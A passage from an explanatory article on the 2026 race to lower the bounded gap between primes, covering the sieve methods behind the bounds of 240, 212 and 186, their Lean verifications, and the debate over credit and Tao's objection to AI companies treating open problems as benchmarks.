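This lets small prime factors of E make up for a large prime factor of D. Suppose D is near K = x^0.274 and E is near L = x^0.25, and ignore y. If D had to pass the test by itself, its largest prime factor could be at most about x^0.069. With the even split f(p) = g(p) = p^(3/2), the limit rises to about x^0.11.

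An uneven split is better still. OpenAI takes f(p) to be the smaller of p^(3/2) and L^(23/40), and g(p) = p³/f(p). In this example, the largest prime factor of D can be as large as x^0.13, while the limit for E drops only from x^0.1 to about x^0.098.

Unlike those for the earlier region, these conditions depend on the prime factors of the divisors. Stadlmann counts any coordinate above δ as large, even if the corresponding divisor is a product of many small primes. A divisor near x^0.1 made up of small primes would therefore use up most of the cap in her region. OpenAI restricts only a divisor's large prime factors.

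### Recovering part of the discarded square

OpenAI recovers part of b² with a further divisor sum c that approximates part of b. Since (b − c)² cannot be negative,

b² ≥ 2bc − c².

The right-hand side is useful if c is close to part of b and contains only short products. The proof constructs c as the difference between two sums over the other 39 divisors. The smaller sum is a. The larger sum covers a region that contains the region for a, and its products can go up to x^0.251.

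The moduli in c² go up to only x^0.502, but those in bc go up to x^0.5253, just beyond the limit of x^0.525 for the primes. The proof therefore needs a prime minorant for the bc term. Stadlmann's 2025 paper constructs a minorant ρ with level 0.5253, which loses at most 1/50,000 of the primes. OpenAI replaces the sum of 2bc over primes with the sum of 2bcρ.

Let s be the prime indicator minus ρ. It is never negative, and it is non-zero only at certain products of five primes. Replacing the primes by ρ leaves an error of 2bcs. For any η > 0,

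|2bcs| ≤ ηb²s + c²s/η.

The sum of c²s is small because both the primes and ρ have distribution estimates for the shorter moduli in c². The sum of b²s is harder to bound, because b² contains the long moduli that the method was meant to avoid. Although s is rarely non-zero, that alone doesn't make the sum small, since b² might be unusually large where s is non-zero.

OpenAI therefore bounds s from above. For squarefree numbers, s is at most 12/5 times the number of pairs of prime factors whose product is below x^0.40481. A product of five primes has ten pairs, so this bound is at most 24, which matches Stadlmann's lower bound of −24 for ρ. For each pair, a classical Selberg sieve bounds the sum by counting integers in progressions, using no information about primes. Non-squarefree exceptions are too rare to matter.

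Let E₀ be the contribution that the whole of b² would make, and let J₊ be the contribution of the part that c approximates. With the best η, the proof recovers at least

(0.99998 · √J₊ − 0.0026 · √E₀)²

whenever the number inside the brackets is positive. For example, if J₊ were a tenth of E₀, the proof would recover about 0.098 E₀ out of a possible 0.1 E₀.

This also avoids most of the penalty of 24b² in Stadlmann's general criterion, because OpenAI keeps the actual primes in the main sum and uses ρ only in the correction. The only extra requirement is that every prime factor of a divisor in the weight be at most x^0.19037. The minorant is zero at numbers with a prime factor below x^0.19038, so no divisor in the weight other than 1 divides a number where the minorant is nonzero.

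### The final inequality for k = 40

The integrals also have to account for the prime factors of each divisor, so OpenAI records the total size of the small ones and the size of each large one. The integrals use the Dickman function, which gives the proportion of numbers with no prime factor above a given size. If no coordinate can exceed the limit on prime factors, and F depends only on the sizes of the divisors, the integrals become the usual I and J.

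The chosen F is a step function instead of a polynomial. A program first computes the ratio on a larger, simpler region that limits only the sizes of the prime factors and the total size. It then subtracts an upper bound for the part that the exact dense-divisibility conditions exclude. With the threshold rescaled to 1, the simpler region gives a ratio above 1.000206, and the exclusions lower it by at most about 0.000183. This leaves a margin of slightly more than 1/50,000.

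The margin for 212 is about fifty times larger. The smaller margin is still enough for a proof because the program uses interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds at every step.

### What the proofs share, and what a computer has checked

| | Stadlmann | Charton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 240 | 212 | 186 |
| k | 49 | 45 | 40 |
| Region | caps on the sum of large coordinates | same form, with smaller δ and caps that rise in ten steps | paired conditions on the prime factors of two divisor products |
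| Estimates beyond x^(1/2) | five estimates, restated for the divisors they use | the same five | two from Polymath for bilinear sums and one for Type III sums, plus Stadlmann's 2025 estimate for triply densely divisible moduli |
| Minorant | the primes themselves | the primes themselves | Stadlmann's 2025 minorant, only in the correction |
| Lean proof | none | covers the deduction from the analytic estimates and the final ratio | covers everything except two bounds for exponential sums and the numerical bounds |

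Charton and colleagues credit the main analytic ideas to Stadlmann, including the region, the restated estimates and the method of building divisors from rough and smooth factors. An appendix lists each of her results and how it differs in the new proof. Their own contributions are the new parameters, the exact check of all configurations and the treatment of moduli near x^(1/2).

The 186 proof takes the estimate with exponent 0.525 and the minorant from Stadlmann's 2025 paper. It also corrects some details in her construction of the minorant, such as an unnecessary ordering condition on two primes, without changing the minorant. The paired conditions and the recovery of part of b² do not come from her 2026 proof, which OpenAI describes as "independent concurrent work".

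Both teams produced Lean proofs, but these cover different parts of the argument. The AI system AxiomProver wrote the proof for 212. That proof assumes the five distribution estimates, a version of the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, the decomposition of the primes into convolutions, and the inequality for the ratio. Lean checks that the bound of 212 follows from these assumptions. A separate exact computation verifies the ratio.

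The Lean proof for 186 goes much further, because it includes the proofs of the distribution estimates. Its analytic assumptions are two known bounds for sums modulo a prime p:

- A normalised Kloosterman sum in three variables is at most 3 in absolute value.
- A certain sum of products of two ordinary Kloosterman sums is at most 8p^(3/2) in absolute value.

Both bounds come from Deligne's work. The proof also assumes the numerical bounds for the integrals and the caps, which a separate Python program verifies. MathWorld reports that a second program, Nanoda, checked the Lean proof, and that another tool, Comparator, confirmed that the formal theorem matches the specified statement.

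### Other preprints and the current record

Several other proofs appeared in the same week. MathWorld lists a bound of 236 (corresponding to k = 48) by Shiva Kintali, dated 1 September. Kintali developed it with Claude, ChatGPT and two open-weight models. MathWorld also lists a second proof of 240, dated 2 September, which Hanxin Zhang attributes to GPT-5.6 Sol. Song and Yue (2026), in *Bounded Gaps Between Primes: An Upper Bound of 236*, cite Stadlmann's 240 as the previous best. They submitted their paper to the Cryptology ePrint Archive on 4 September, a day after the release of the 212 and 186 proofs.

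According to Su's account in 韩, Anthropic also announced a bound of 188 on 3 September, shortly after Axiom Math's announcement. This bound corresponds to k = 41. Lewulis also cites a 2026 paper by Annanay Kapila that improves the bounds for runs of three to six primes.

As of early December 2026, 186 appears to be the best bound for pairs of primes. It is the lowest in MathWorld's list of 7 September, and Lewulis cited nothing lower in October. Su expected other researchers or AI teams to improve it soon. The next value this method could give is 182, which would require a proof for k = 39.

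## How was the result published, checked and credited?

Stadlmann posted her proof in the middle of a race that few people outside the AI companies knew about. These are the main dates in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Weijie Su starts work on the problem with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra |
| 17 August | Axiom Math releases a computer-checked proof of the old bound, 246 |
| 22 August | A public post passes on a rumour that an AI company has a much better bound |
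| 30 August | Date on OpenAI's paper proving 186 |
| 31 August | Stadlmann posts her proof of 240 |
| 3 September | Axiom announces 212, Anthropic 188 and OpenAI 186 |

### A computer-checked proof of 246

In Axiom's August project, Chen and colleagues wanted a computer to check a proof that mathematicians had accepted for twelve years, not to lower the bound. They list 42 contributors, eight of them for the mathematics, including the number theorists Ken Ono and Jesse Thorner.

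They first wrote a blueprint, which gives every definition and lemma a label, an exact statement and a list of the earlier results it uses. These lists form a graph that shows the order in which to prove the lemmas. Axiom's AI system, AxiomProver, then wrote the proofs in Lean. It used Mathlib, Lean's general mathematics library, and a collection of results about primes by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao. The team reviewed the code and organised it into a library. The library covers most of Maynard's paper, but only the part of Polymath's that proves the bound of 246, including the numerical step.

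Chen and colleagues state in the blueprint's abstract that they assume the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem "and no other results". That theorem has been standard since 1965, so an error in the bound of 246 is now very unlikely.

Stadlmann's sieve follows the same steps as Polymath's, with a different region and different distribution estimates. Axiom therefore already had much of the relevant sieve theory in Lean when her preprint appeared. This probably helped it announce a better bound, with a partial Lean proof, only three days later.

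### Did a rumour bring the preprint forward?

On 22 August theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a Mastodon server for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that an unnamed AI company had lowered the bound "significantly". The company was allegedly holding the result back to maximise publicity, perhaps until it released a new model.

OpenAI announced its bound in the week it released GPT-6 Astra, and its paper is dated four days before the release. According to Su, the work was only a week old when the rumour appeared, so the company can't have been holding back a result for long at that point. The dates could reflect a short delay for publicity, or the time needed to finish the proof and prepare the files.

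Stadlmann posted her preprint nine days after the rumour appeared. In the introduction, she gives "limited resources and limited time" as the reason for presenting only a modest improvement, but she does not say what limited her time. On 3 September theHigherGeometer suggested that the rumour might have been part of the reason.

*陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* (梦晨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives a fuller account, citing Wikipedia. By this account, Stadlmann had had a first proof for several months and was working on a stronger result. When she heard that OpenAI was about to publish on the same problem, she reportedly uploaded what she had and acknowledged that she could not compete with a company's computing power. Kowal also says that news of OpenAI's work was one reason for the timing.

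This evidence is second-hand, since neither article quotes her directly, and both may rely on the same original report. But the account fits the preprint, because her main propositions are more general than 240 requires and she had not yet prepared her program for release. The rumour therefore probably did affect when she published.

梦晨 reports that Stadlmann spent two years on the project and used no AI tools for the mathematics, the code or the writing. In the same article, Tao describes her as working alone with traditional numerical computation instead of modern AI tools. Maynard, her doctoral supervisor, considers computation one of her strengths and a key to the result. The preprint is consistent with his view, since much of the work in it goes into making integrals in 49 variables computable.

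### The announcements of 3 September

Axiom announced its bound of 212 that morning, according to 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026). A few hours later, OpenAI released a paper and a public code repository for a bound of 186. Tony Feng, a mathematician at Berkeley, told Axiom that it might no longer hold the world record, because OpenAI had just posted 186. Ono, who had contributed to Axiom's earlier project and so was not a neutral observer, called it the craziest day in the history of number theory.

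Some of the first reports had the numbers wrong. 梦晨 gives 220 for Axiom and 260 for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.1, but Axiom's paper proves 212, and 260 would have been worse than the 2014 record. Su's figure of 188 for Anthropic is much more plausible.

Kowal writes that OpenAI was working on large gaps between primes and used the same model to study small gaps. This would explain why OpenAI had results on both problems at about the same time.

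A day later, an even lower bound appeared in *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript on the website of UCLA's mathematics department. It lists GPT-6 Astra as its author and Romyar Sharifi as the person who prompted it. Neither MathWorld nor Lewulis mentions the manuscript, so 186 is the lowest bound that other authors cite, though a lower one may have been proved.

### How others have examined the proof of 240

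The bound of 240 no longer depends on Stadlmann's own proof. OpenAI's Lean proof shows that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, which implies her bound. It does not use the region or the restated estimates from her 2026 paper, so it does not test whether her own argument is complete.

The proof of the 212 bound is a better test of that, because it uses the same argument with different parameters. In an appendix, Charton and colleagues go through Stadlmann's paper statement by statement and mark which results they use unchanged, specialise or strengthen. They found two points in her distribution estimates that needed repair.

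One problem is that Stadlmann's Type I estimate is missing an assumption. The lemma as printed is therefore too general, but her use of it should be sound, because the sequences that come from splitting up the primes normally satisfy the assumption.

The other is the gap just below x^(1/2), which Charton and colleagues closed with a small reserve in the capacities of the groups. Stadlmann's parameters leave far more room. Near x^(1/2), her largest Type IIc group can hold rough factors whose exponents add up to 0.344, and she never uses more than 0.32. The same repair should therefore work for her bound of 240.

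The remaining errors, such as the misprint in Theorem 1 and the two different values given for the highest degree of the polynomials, are smaller, and none changes the method.

Two parts of the proof are harder to check. The first is the final inequality for k = 49, because the preprint contains neither the coefficients of the function F nor the program that computed the integrals. To confirm the ratio directly, someone would have to write a similar program and run it for days. Axiom's exact ratio for k = 45 shows that this kind of region works, but it comes from a separate calculation with different parameters.

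The second is the set of five distribution estimates, which Axiom's Lean proof assumes. They therefore still rest on the older papers and on Stadlmann's list of changes to those proofs. An error there would also affect Axiom's proof of 212, but not OpenAI's proof of 186, because its Lean version proves the estimates it needs.

### Who should get the credit?

In its paper, Axiom credits Stadlmann with the main analytic ideas and claims only the improvements that lowered k from 49 to 45. It is less clear whether it was fair to make those improvements so quickly. Kowal reports that mathematicians consider a bound of 212 close to what Stadlmann could have reached with more time and computing power. Anyone was free to take up her suggestion that the method could go further, but a company with a computing cluster could do so before she could.

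OpenAI had less need of her new paper and relied on her 2025 paper instead. It credits the proof of 186 to GPT-6 Astra. It calls the paper on 240 independent concurrent work and lists it as "forthcoming", which suggests that someone at OpenAI knew about her proof before she posted it, just as she seems to have known about theirs. But the main new ideas in OpenAI's proof do not appear in hers, which supports the claim of independence, at least for those parts.

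In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) writes that mathematicians expect anyone who proves a theorem to explain, at a minimum, which steps needed new ideas and which were already known. They also expect the author to improve on earlier papers that explained important ideas badly. Huiberts accuses OpenAI of failing to do this, but she is writing about a later release of 372 results in 719 files. Axiom's appendix does well by the same standard. OpenAI's prime gaps paper also does better than that release, since it identifies the estimates it takes from Polymath and Stadlmann.

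### Tao's objection to the race

Tao, who helped lead the Polymath project that set the old record, reacted on the day of the announcements. According to theHigherGeometer, he used the phrase "unedifying spectacle" and mentioned a third company without naming it. The company was probably Anthropic.

Two days later, Tao (2026) proposed that AI companies should compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight rather than to solve an open problem. He had explained why in a longer post, which 梦晨 summarises. In it, he imagines that today's AI companies already existed in 2005, when Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım found their method.

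In this imagined history, several companies spend millions of dollars on computing, lower the bound to the low hundreds within a month, and move on to another benchmark. Nobody writes up the arguments properly, and most mathematicians leave the field because further progress seems to require enormous computing power. Around 2010, one of the few who remain extracts the equivalent of Maynard's sieve from hundreds of pages of AI output, but keeps it secret for fear of starting another race. In 2013, Zhang is still working in a sandwich shop, and Maynard has turned to other problems.

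Tao is concerned that a smaller bound alone would not have given mathematicians Maynard's sieve, which became a standard tool for other problems in number theory and is now taught in advanced courses. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target.

He blames the way people chose to use AI rather than AI itself. In his view, they deliberately used it only to get a number, without working with specialists, writing papers for peer review or trying to understand the result. His better example is Erdős problem 1026, where people and AI worked together and learned something about the field as well as finding the answer. He also recalls some of the same faults in the weeks after Zhang's 2013 proof, when time pressure led authors to write and check their work less carefully. He proposed the Polymath project on 4 June 2013 to turn that competition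 into a collaboration.

The events of 2026 support part of this argument. Axiom released its paper as a preliminary draft that still contained traces of earlier parameters, and Stadlmann's preprint also looks unfinished in places. But Axiom and OpenAI both published papers that explain their methods, and OpenAI's contains ideas that other mathematicians can study and reuse. The companies Tao imagined left no such papers or ideas. It will take years to find out whether number theorists will absorb the new ideas as they absorbed Maynard's.

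Tao also worries that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas. Willison (2026) quotes him on 9 September as warning that even a rumour about someone's research can set off a massive AI effort to "flatten" the problem. Tao did not name a case in that passage. With prime gaps, the best-documented effect was the reverse: a rumour about a company's result seems to have made Stadlmann publish early. The outcome was much the same, because she lost the time she needed to develop her method.

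One possible remedy is to keep some problems away from automated solvers. Tao suggested this at the International Congress of Mathematicians in August, to protect problems that are useful for training new mathematicians. He conceded that it would be hard to enforce, but compared it to the social pressure against spoiling the plots of films. A rumour of new work on prime gaps was already spreading by then, or began soon after. It's hard to see how such a convention would have worked for a problem with a public record and a single number to beat.

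The dispute soon became part of a larger one. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that this set off another debate over how to divide the credit between people and machines. Mackenzie (2026) presented the prime gaps race as a further controversy around OpenAI in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*.

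On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding it. Prime gaps are an unusually clear example, since Stadlmann's paper lowered the bound by only 6 but introduced the method that Axiom then used to lower it by another 28.
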